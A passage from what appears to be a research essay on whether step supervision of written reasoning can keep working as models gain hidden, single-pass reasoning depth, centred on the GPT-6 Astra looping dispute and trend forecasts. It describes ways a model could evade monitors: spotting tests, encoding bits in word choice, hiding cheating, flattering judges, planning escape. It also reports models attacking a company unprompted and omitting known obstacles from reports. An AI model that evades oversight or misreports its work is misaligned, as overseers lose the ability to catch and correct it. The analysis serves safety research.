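For example, the state could be a single number, s. If one token changes s to 0.5s + 3 and the next doubles the result and adds 1, the two updates together change s to 2(0.5s + 3) + 1, or s + 7. Like the original updates, the combined one multiplies s by one number (here 1) and adds another. A computer can therefore combine updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, getting through 1,000 tokens in ten rounds. Kimi-K3's states are grids of numbers, so each round takes several steps, but the number of rounds still grows very slowly as the text gets longer.

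In a full-bandwidth transformer, each update from one token to the next is an entire pass through the network, and nobody knows a general way to combine such passes. Kimi-K3's running states stay within their own layers, so they don't carry results from later layers back to earlier ones. Redwood Research therefore places Kimi-K3's depth moderately above that of a standard transformer. If 1,000 tokens carried the hidden state of an entire pass, the depth would be 1,000 times greater.

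### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. The next day, The Information's programme *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* discussed the security risks of the model's "new looping reasoning architecture." According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos en seguridad* (2026), the original report also said that Astra makes only limited use of the technique and that its chain of thought should remain readable.

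Before OpenAI replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs an AI safety standards non-profit, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, didn't know whether Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but he worried that OpenAI could go on to increase the looping enormously and make monitoring impossible. Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood, warned that the change could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date," Tech Brew reported.

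Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said preserving the monitoring of written reasoning was a central goal of OpenAI's research.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with detailed technical specifications. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that using recurrent depth was "potentially reckless". Several OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to, and Wildeford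 noted that reading their written reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

Kokotajlo's prediction is plausible. Xiong and colleagues report that Inkling 2 Mini, a Thinking Machines Lab model, runs its middle layers three times for each token. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed recurrent depth too, but this claim is third-hand, taken from TechCrunch's account of The Information's report.

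It isn't certain that Astra loops. Kahn treats looping as a fact and says that OpenAI researchers described limiting it to keep the model's reasoning readable. But the Pachocki quotes he includes don't confirm it, and Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 concerns only depth. Raschka, writing the week after Astra's release, said that OpenAI had not officially confirmed the report. He thinks it is highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. Pachocki promised to share more details of the design later.

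The limit is also vague. OpenAI has never said how many layers GPT-4 has, and Pachocki didn't say how he counted depth. His figure doesn't show how many times Astra could repeat its layers if OpenAI raised the limit. A developer could train a model to work with 30 runs of a block but release it with a limit of three.

### Why a larger ordinary model raises the same problem

Raschka thinks the alarm about looping is exaggerated. In a short note on the report, he points out that repeating layers doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning. A looped model may need fewer written steps because it does more computation before each token, but so may a larger ordinary model. In his longer article, he compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which needs about 80% more tokens to perform as well, yet people didn't treat Sol's shorter reasoning as a scandal.

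He is right that it makes little difference to a judge of reasoning steps whether the network skipped a step by looping or by being larger. Either way, the judge can't reward or penalise a step the model never writes. But shorter reasoning isn't always a loss. Raschka notes that a more capable model may write less because it makes fewer mistakes to correct, and a judge doesn't need to see those corrections.

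But a developer can increase looping much more quickly than size. To make an ordinary model deeper, a company has to train a new one, and most of the growth in such models goes into width or experts. Anyone running Geiping and colleagues' model can raise the number of repetitions from 8 to 64, which increases its depth from 36 layers to 260 without further training. This works because the researchers varied the number of repetitions during training. If OpenAI trained Astra in a similar way, Shlegeris's worry is justified. If it used a fixed number of repetitions, as Nanbeige's developers did, adding more might not work.

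### Could a factor of two explain Astra's gains?

Astra's large improvement without written reasoning is relative to the models just before it, so they are the relevant comparison. Pachocki instead compared Astra with GPT-4, and that statement would be true even if OpenAI had added no depth. Redwood's suggestion that Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors is an inference.

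A doubling of depth would fit some of the results well. Rohan Subramani estimates that Astra can follow chains of facts about twice as long as Sol could. A network twice as deep can find about twice as many facts if each one takes the same number of layers to find.

More depth could also produce a large jump in scores, because a network that is slightly too shallow for a puzzle may fail it every time. If most puzzles in a test need between 70 and 110 layers, a 60-layer network might solve almost none of them and a 120-layer network almost all. Astra's rise from 1% to 55% on the harder coloured grids therefore doesn't require a 55-fold increase in depth or anything else.

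Other results are harder to explain this way. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the horizon for competition mathematics rose almost ninefold from Sol to Astra. Even if depth had tripled, nearly another factor of three would remain unexplained, although the horizon is measured in human minutes, which are only a rough guide to serial steps.

Astra also improved by 25 points on advanced science questions, which depend partly on knowledge. Looping adds almost nothing to what a network can memorize, so something else probably contributed. Astra gained only six points on Sudoku, which should benefit from repeated layers because a solver applies the same few rules over and over. Sudoku may need far more than twice the depth, but even so, Astra's other gains can't all come from being better at long serial work.

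The experiments on looping don't suggest a dramatic effect either. In *SMELT*, networks with one and a half times the depth saved at most 18% of their training computation. Raschka believes Astra succeeded mainly because of better training methods and data. Pachocki also expects better training to let models do more without written reasoning.

Having two or three times the depth probably helped Astra with long chains of facts and some puzzles, but it is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. OpenAI could test this by training two versions of a smaller model on the same data, one looped and one not, and preventing both from writing out their reasoning. Redwood says the public evidence is also consistent with greater depth being a significant reason why Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, although the cause remains unclear.

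Neither explanation should reassure anyone who relies on the limits of a single pass. If most of the gains came from greater depth, companies could get further gains by repeating the layers more times. If most came from training, limiting depth would not have prevented them.

### Proposals to disclose or limit depth

Redwood wants AI companies to publish the opaque depth of their models. Pachocki's statement comes close by comparing secret designs with an older model, GPT-4, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that comparison. Redwood would prefer companies to compare their models with an open one. It argues that even modest increases should be published, because a single doubling through looping equals years of ordinary growth in depth.

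For models that can vary the number of loops, Redwood thinks the most important figure is the greatest depth the company uses in practice. It thinks the greatest depth at which the model could readily perform well would also be informative, and this figure would directly address Shlegeris's worry. Redwood also wants companies to say when they train a shallow model on the outputs of a deep one, since the shallow model might learn skills it could not have developed alone.

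Publishing a model's depth wouldn't limit that depth. Zvi Mowshowitz has suggested that regulation may be needed to stop companies from competing to build ever less readable models, according to Infobae. Pachocki's statement describes OpenAI's current models and includes no promise about later ones. A limit on depth would have to account for designs such as Kimi-K3's, whose extra depth may be less dangerous than the same depth from ordinary layers.

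Redwood also worries that models that already reason in hidden states will begin to exchange those states instead of text. Even an exact limit on depth would not cover this change, because the longest chain of steps may hardly grow while the amount of unreadable computation could grow enormously. Redwood therefore proposes a second measure, the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text. It expects that building deeply recurrent models may take a lot of research, but that connecting them this way afterwards may be very easy.

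## How much hidden reasoning would defeat step supervision, and when it might fit in one pass

Whether step supervision works on a model depends on both the model's depth and how much reasoning a harmful act takes. Deciding whether to obey an instruction takes far less reasoning than planning months of deception. Models will therefore be able to do some kinds of reasoning in a single pass long before others.

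### From a single choice to a long strategy

Ward and colleagues think that three minutes of human-equivalent reasoning, the horizon they estimated for GPT-5.5, might be enough for some decisions a model makes all at once. Their examples are whether to comply with an instruction, whether a scenario looks like a test, and which of several visible options to take.

A model that recognizes a test without writing that it has done so could undermine step supervision. Suppose a model cuts corners whenever nobody seems to be checking. In a training task, it notices that the file names look invented, so it works carefully and writes steps that the judge rewards. The model learns to work carefully when file names look invented, without ever having to write the word "test". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models that followed GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6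 Astra as already highly aware of being evaluated, including when it didn't write about it. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness.

To fool a judge, a model also has to work out what the judge knows. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* includes a benchmark named after the Sally-Anne test. In the original psychology test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 59% of the benchmark's questions right and Astra got 99%. On numerical questions about strategic scheming, the scores were 68% and 92%. But these questions direct the model's attention to the right problem, and it is harder to notice in the middle of a coding task that a judge has missed something.

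A short concealed plan takes more thought than a single choice, and readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about how much more. One argued that if the horizons are at all representative of planning, even four minutes is plenty, let alone 15 or 60, because a person could use that time to consider whether they wanted to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help them look for a way out. A model could also repeat this as often as it liked during a long task, the reader added. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes isn't enough for real long-term planning, evading good monitors, or copying itself out of a company's servers. This second reader was assuming that the company was moderately competent and that Astra hadn't deliberately done badly on the tests, but doubted both assumptions, especially the one about competence.

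Both views could be right, because they concern different tasks. Four minutes might be enough to form an intention and choose the next move, but not to carry out a whole escape against good monitoring. Choosing the next move is already a problem for a judge that scores reasoning steps. For example, a model that has to free up disk space might propose listing the other machines it can reach, "to look for duplicate files". A person could think of that excuse in a minute, and the judge would reward the step because it looks sensible.

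Ward and colleagues doubt that three minutes is enough for a model to decide to "training-game", which means behaving well in training to gain something later, or to collude with other copies of itself. They think 25 minutes would allow much more subversion. Redwood Research puts long strategies like these, including a plot to disempower humanity, among tasks that seem to need a lot of serial thinking, but doesn't estimate how many minutes or steps they would take.

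Fabien Roger's guess of more than 2,000 serial steps rested on a comparison with the brain, at one step per millisecond. At that rate, a question that takes a person three minutes would need 180,000 steps, yet GPT-5.5 answers about half of such questions in a single pass. Redwood knows of no open model with written reasoning whose opaque depth exceeds 17,000 steps, and it would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Even if GPT-5.5 has 34,000 steps, each a small piece of arithmetic, it answers the ones it gets right with less than a fifth of the steps the comparison implies.

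Memorized results and parallel methods may explain the gap, but either way, nobody can convert human thinking time into network steps by counting neuron firings. A plan that takes a person several minutes might fit into a few hundred layers, so Roger's analogy only weakly supports his figure of 2,000. That figure could still be right, but there is no good evidence for any particular number.

### Why a thousand short thoughts are not one long one

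If a model took a thousand written steps to finish a long task and could do four minutes of hidden thinking before each one, its hidden thinking would total about 67 hours. A person could plan something elaborate in that much continuous thought. The model couldn't use the time in the same way, because it has to start each thought again at the bottom layer.

Suppose a 60-layer network has to work through a plan with four stages, A, B, C and D, and each stage needs 20 layers and the result of the stage before. In one pass, the network finishes A at layer 20, B at layer 40 and C at layer 60. A later pass can read the results of A and B through attention, but only in layers above the ones that produced them, and by then it could have computed them itself. It can't read the result of C, because there is no layer above the sixtieth. It can redo C, but then it has no layers left for D. More passes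 won't complete D unless the model puts something about C into the text.

A better comparison is a thousand people who each think for four minutes and can read everything the others have written. They could get a lot done on a job that splits into separate parts, and so could the model. While it writes about something else, a hundred passes could each assess a different file, and a later pass could compare the results. The assessments would have to finish in early enough layers to leave later ones for the comparison. Like filler tokens, the extra passes let the model do more hidden work in parallel, but they don't allow a longer chain of hidden steps.

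A model can also carry out a long plan without remembering it. A chess player who forgot every earlier thought could still win by looking at the board and finding a good move each time. Similarly, the model's visible actions record its progress, so if the next harmful move is always obvious within four minutes from what is already in the text, each pass can work it out afresh. The hidden minutes don't add up to 67 hours of reasoning, but a plan can still last 67 hours if no single part of it takes long to think of. Plans that need one long piece of reasoning before the first move remain out of reach.

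A model can pass some information between steps through its choice of words. If it can choose freely between "big" and "large", its choice can carry one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Seven such choices can encode a line number between 1 and 100. But this works only if the judge misses the pattern and later passes can decode it. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of Astra concealing reasoning in ordinary text, and takes this as a sign that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra's benchmark results fit this. It scored 75% at hiding messages in ordinary text, compared with 74% for GPT-5.5, despite its large improvement in unwritten reasoning.

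Redwood describes a way to look for such codes. After every few steps, a second model rewrites the reasoning and keeps only what a person would understand from it. For example, it could replace an unexplained 20-digit number with a different random one. If the first model still performs just as well, it probably doesn't depend on anything hidden in the wording. Today's models sometimes do somewhat worse after rewording, partly because the rewording removes expressions of doubt, but Redwood cites evidence from Anthropic that training can make a model more robust to this. Rewording wouldn't affect a plan that the model works out afresh in every pass, because that plan is never in the text.

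A model with software tools can also save a result in a file and read it later, or write a program that does thousands of sequential operations. Redwood doesn't count the computer as part of the AI system, so neither adds to the model's opaque depth. The file and the program are at least visible, and a judge can ask what they are for.

### Ten judgements in a row

Suppose a concealed plan depends on ten judgements, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. This matters because Astra's 80% horizon is only one to two minutes, far below its 50% horizon. The fitted curve that gives Astra a 50% horizon of 19 minutes also gives the length of judgement it could make at other success rates:

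| Success rate for each judgement | Human time for each judgement | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 minutes | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1.5 minutes | 11% |
| 93% | 10 seconds | 50% |

Astra could get through the plan half the time only if each judgement needed no more than about ten seconds of human thought. That figure is rough because the curve fits Astra's results badly, but having one good hidden idea is still much easier than having ten in a row.

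The 11% assumes that the mistakes are independent, which they may not be, since the same network makes all ten judgements. If the only thing the network might get wrong is who reads the logs, then whenever it gets that right, all ten judgements are right, and its chance of success stays at 80%.

A model may also be able to recover from a mistake. If it looks in the wrong folder for a password, it can read the result and look in another. But if it wrongly concludes that nobody is watching, it may be caught before it can carry out its plan. Compounding errors therefore protect developers best when a single mistake exposes the model.

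Repeated attempts weaken the protection. If each attempt has an 11% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds about 90% of the time. On average, though, about eight attempts fail before the first success, and each failure is a chance to catch the model if it leaves traces and somebody looks for them. In training, catching failures can also help the model succeed, because a judge who spots a suspicious step and withholds the reward trains the model not to make that mistake again. If this raised the model's success rate for each judgement from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting all ten right would rise from 11% to 60%.

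### What a reward on steps can reach

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the training software takes the judge's score for a written step and changes the network's weights in proportion to

r × ∇ log p(step | text so far)

Here r is the score, p is the probability the network gave to writing that step, and ∇ log p is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. The formula doesn't include the network's reasons for writing the step. But every layer contributed to the probability, so the update also changes the hidden layers, strengthening whatever computation led to approved text and weakening whatever led to rejected text.

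For example, suppose a model writes that it will run all the tests before it changes any code. Nine times out of ten, the computation behind this sentence is about finding bugs, and the other time it is about finding out whether anyone records the test runs. The judge approves the sentence either way, so on average the nine-to-one ratio stays the same.

Now suppose that the computation about monitoring also makes the model better at guessing what the judge likes, so that its steps win approval 80% of the time instead of 70%. If each round of training multiplied each computation's share by its approval rate, the monitoring computation would grow from a tenth of cases to half in about 17 rounds. If the approval rates were swapped, it would shrink to about 1% in the same time. Real training is messier, but the example shows that step rewards discourage hidden reasoning only when it makes the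 steps look worse to the judge.

Unlike outcome rewards, step rewards give the model no direct reason to develop long hidden plans, provided the judge scores each step before anyone knows how it turned out. A hidden plan then earns no extra reward if it succeeds fifty steps later. This advantage disappears if the developer also rewards the final result, because a plan that improves the result is then rewarded however long it took to work.

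Step rewards encourage a model to predict the judge's opinion, which takes only a short judgement. Korbak and colleagues discuss older models that write out their thinking only when asked. They consider that text less trustworthy because it is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the model's output. Step supervision deliberately puts newer models' reasoning under similar pressure. A model could therefore learn to flatter the judge well before it could plan a takeover in one pass. Flattery is much less dangerous, but it would make the judge's approval weaker evidence.

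The reward can also strengthen hidden preparation across several steps. Redwood notes that training constantly adjusts the middle of a transformer to make it more useful to later passes, which read its contents through attention. So if the judge rewards the fifth sentence, training can strengthen unwritten work the network did while producing the first. But the corrections don't pass back through the chosen words, so training can't fine-tune a word into a better code for the next pass, as it can the numbers inside the network. The model has to find a useful code by trial and error, among sentences it was already fairly likely to write.

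Training can make a model conceal its cheating without any hidden planning. The model that Baker and colleagues trained to stop writing about its cheating needn't have reasoned about the monitor. Some of its attempts happened not to mention the cheating, those attempts earned more reward, and training made them more common. Such a model only has to be able to cheat without writing about it. For a simple cheat, such as storing three expected answers in a program, that requires very little hidden reasoning.

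Redwood describes a milder version of the same pressure in ordinary development. If a company keeps changing its model until the monitor stops raising alarms, it may end up with a model that is better at avoiding alarms. Redwood expects this to do some harm in current models and much more in models that can do a lot of serial reasoning in hidden states, because those models can move the reasoning that developers penalise into the hidden states.

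### Forecasts from the measured trend

Ward and colleagues project that if the no-CoT horizon keeps doubling every 373 days, it will reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and about 25 minutes by 2030. They also project that the amount of reasoning o3-mini would have to write will grow to about 3,700 tokens by 2028 and 12,000 by 2030. With the slowest doubling time in their 95% interval, the horizon would still reach almost 10 minutes by 2030. They conclude that monitoring written reasoning could become substantially less effective within a few years, even if models never reason in internal vectors.

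These forecasts follow a line fitted through all the models, and GPT-5.5 was slightly above that line. If we start from GPT-5.5's three minutes instead, the same doubling time gives about 10 minutes at the start of 2028 and 37 minutes at the start of 2030. The fast end of the interval, a doubling every 167 days, would give 14 hours by 2030. The interval allows for outcomes from a short concealed plan to more than a full day's work, so the median forecast is much less precise than it looks.

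Astra reached the range forecast for 2028 to 2030 in September 2026. If its horizon is 19 minutes, that is 2.66 doublings above GPT-5.5's three minutes. At one doubling every 373 days, this growth should have taken 2.7 years. Astra came out a little over four months after GPT-5.5, so it was about 2.4 years ahead of the trend. The lead depends heavily on which estimate of Astra's horizon is right:

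| Astra's 50% horizon | Lead over the trend from GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 1.1 years |
| 15 minutes | 2.0 years |
| 19 minutes | 2.4 years |
| 40 minutes | 3.5 years |
| 60 minutes | 4.0 years |

The Astra researchers say that a horizon in this range would mean progress has sped up significantly since *Think Fast*. One model isn't enough to establish a new rate, though. Going from 3 minutes to 19 in just over four months means doubling about every 50 days, and at that pace a model released in September 2027 would have a horizon of about 50 hours. Few people would forecast that, and the researchers think even 32 hours would be implausible for Astra.

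A single jump could come from a one-time change, such as putting idle layers to use, or from a repeatable one, such as running the same layers more times. The two lead to very different forecasts, but one new model isn't enough to distinguish them. Part of the jump may also come from the measurement, since the 19-minute figure depends on ten imaginary benchmarks and on an instruction that the earlier models never received.

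If Astra was a one-off jump and growth then continues at the old rate, the horizon will reach about 47 minutes at the start of 2028 and three hours at the start of 2030. A reader of the Astra estimate worried that the horizon could reach a couple of hours by September 2027. It would have to double roughly every 137 days, which is close to the rate METR has measured since 2023 for models that can write out their reasoning. No series of models has yet improved that fast without written reasoning, though the pace isn't absurd.

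These rates can be turned into dates for different amounts of hidden reasoning:

| Hidden reasoning needed, in human time | Trend continued from GPT-5.5 | Old rate resumed from Astra at 19 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | late 2026 | already reached |
| 15 minutes | late 2028 | already reached |
| 1 hour | late 2030 | mid-2028 |
| 8 hours | late 2033 | mid-2031 |

All of these dates assume a 50% success rate. If a plan needs judgements that succeed 80% of the time, Astra's starting point is about a minute and a half. At the old rate, models would then manage 15-minute judgements in early 2030 and one-hour judgements in early 2032, as long as the curve kept its present shape. A model capable of long-term scheming at 80% reliability would therefore appear about four years later than one that succeeds half the time.

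The dates are also based on the assumption that planning a crime is about as hard for a model as the average benchmark question that takes a person the same time. Planning a crime could well be harder, as sudoku is for Astra, or easier, if the model has read many descriptions of similar plans.

### Forecasts from depth

If depth is what limits hidden reasoning, the horizon should grow much more slowly. Redwood projects that depth will grow by a factor of 1.22 a year, but doesn't convert that into human minutes. If the horizon grew only in proportion to depth, GPT-5.5's three minutes would become about four at the start of 2028 and six at the start of 2030. Astra's 19 minutes would become 25 and then 37.

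Under the same projection, a 120-layer model would need about four doublings to reach Roger's limit of 2,000 layers, which would take until around 2040. But a developer could pass the limit at once by running a 60-layer network 34 times for each token. Redwood's projection therefore holds only while companies keep to ordinary designs, and Roger's forecast that models would stay below 2,000 layers until 2030 is useful only under the same condition.

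For ordinary designs, the horizon has grown much faster than depth, so the depth forecast has already failed to predict it. The depth forecast is still useful for tasks like repeated squaring. If long strategies turn out to resemble those tasks, its slower prediction will be right for them, and the growth in average benchmark scores will have made the danger look greater than it is.

### Forecasts since September 2026

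OpenAI has since added evidence about what drives the growth. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how different stages of development affect what a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. They found that unwritten reasoning improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some changes to the network's design also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

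The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. They conclude from the two together that models will become harder to monitor as companies scale them up, but they give no date.

That forecast assumes only that base models will keep getting better at predicting text, which is what companies pay for when they train with more data and computing power. If the forecast is right, forecasts based on depth alone are too low, and limiting depth would slow the growth of hidden reasoning without stopping it. Such a limit would also do little about a model's control over its text, which grows for partly different reasons. Adding step rewards to reinforcement learning might increase that control further, though the effect could depend on what the judge rewards.

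Mowshowitz expects monitoring of written reasoning to lose much of its value sooner. In September he thought it was unlikely to last another year if greater capability alone explained its decline. By November, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to fix this, and says the company should expect the monitoring to have little value soon, if not already, in the cases that matter most. He accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

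His forecast depends on how well models evade monitors and what OpenAI does about it, so it could come true even if the no-CoT horizon stopped growing. OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work. Leaving something out takes hardly any hidden reasoning, and a judge who saw only the report could easily reward the model for a job that seemed to have gone smoothly.
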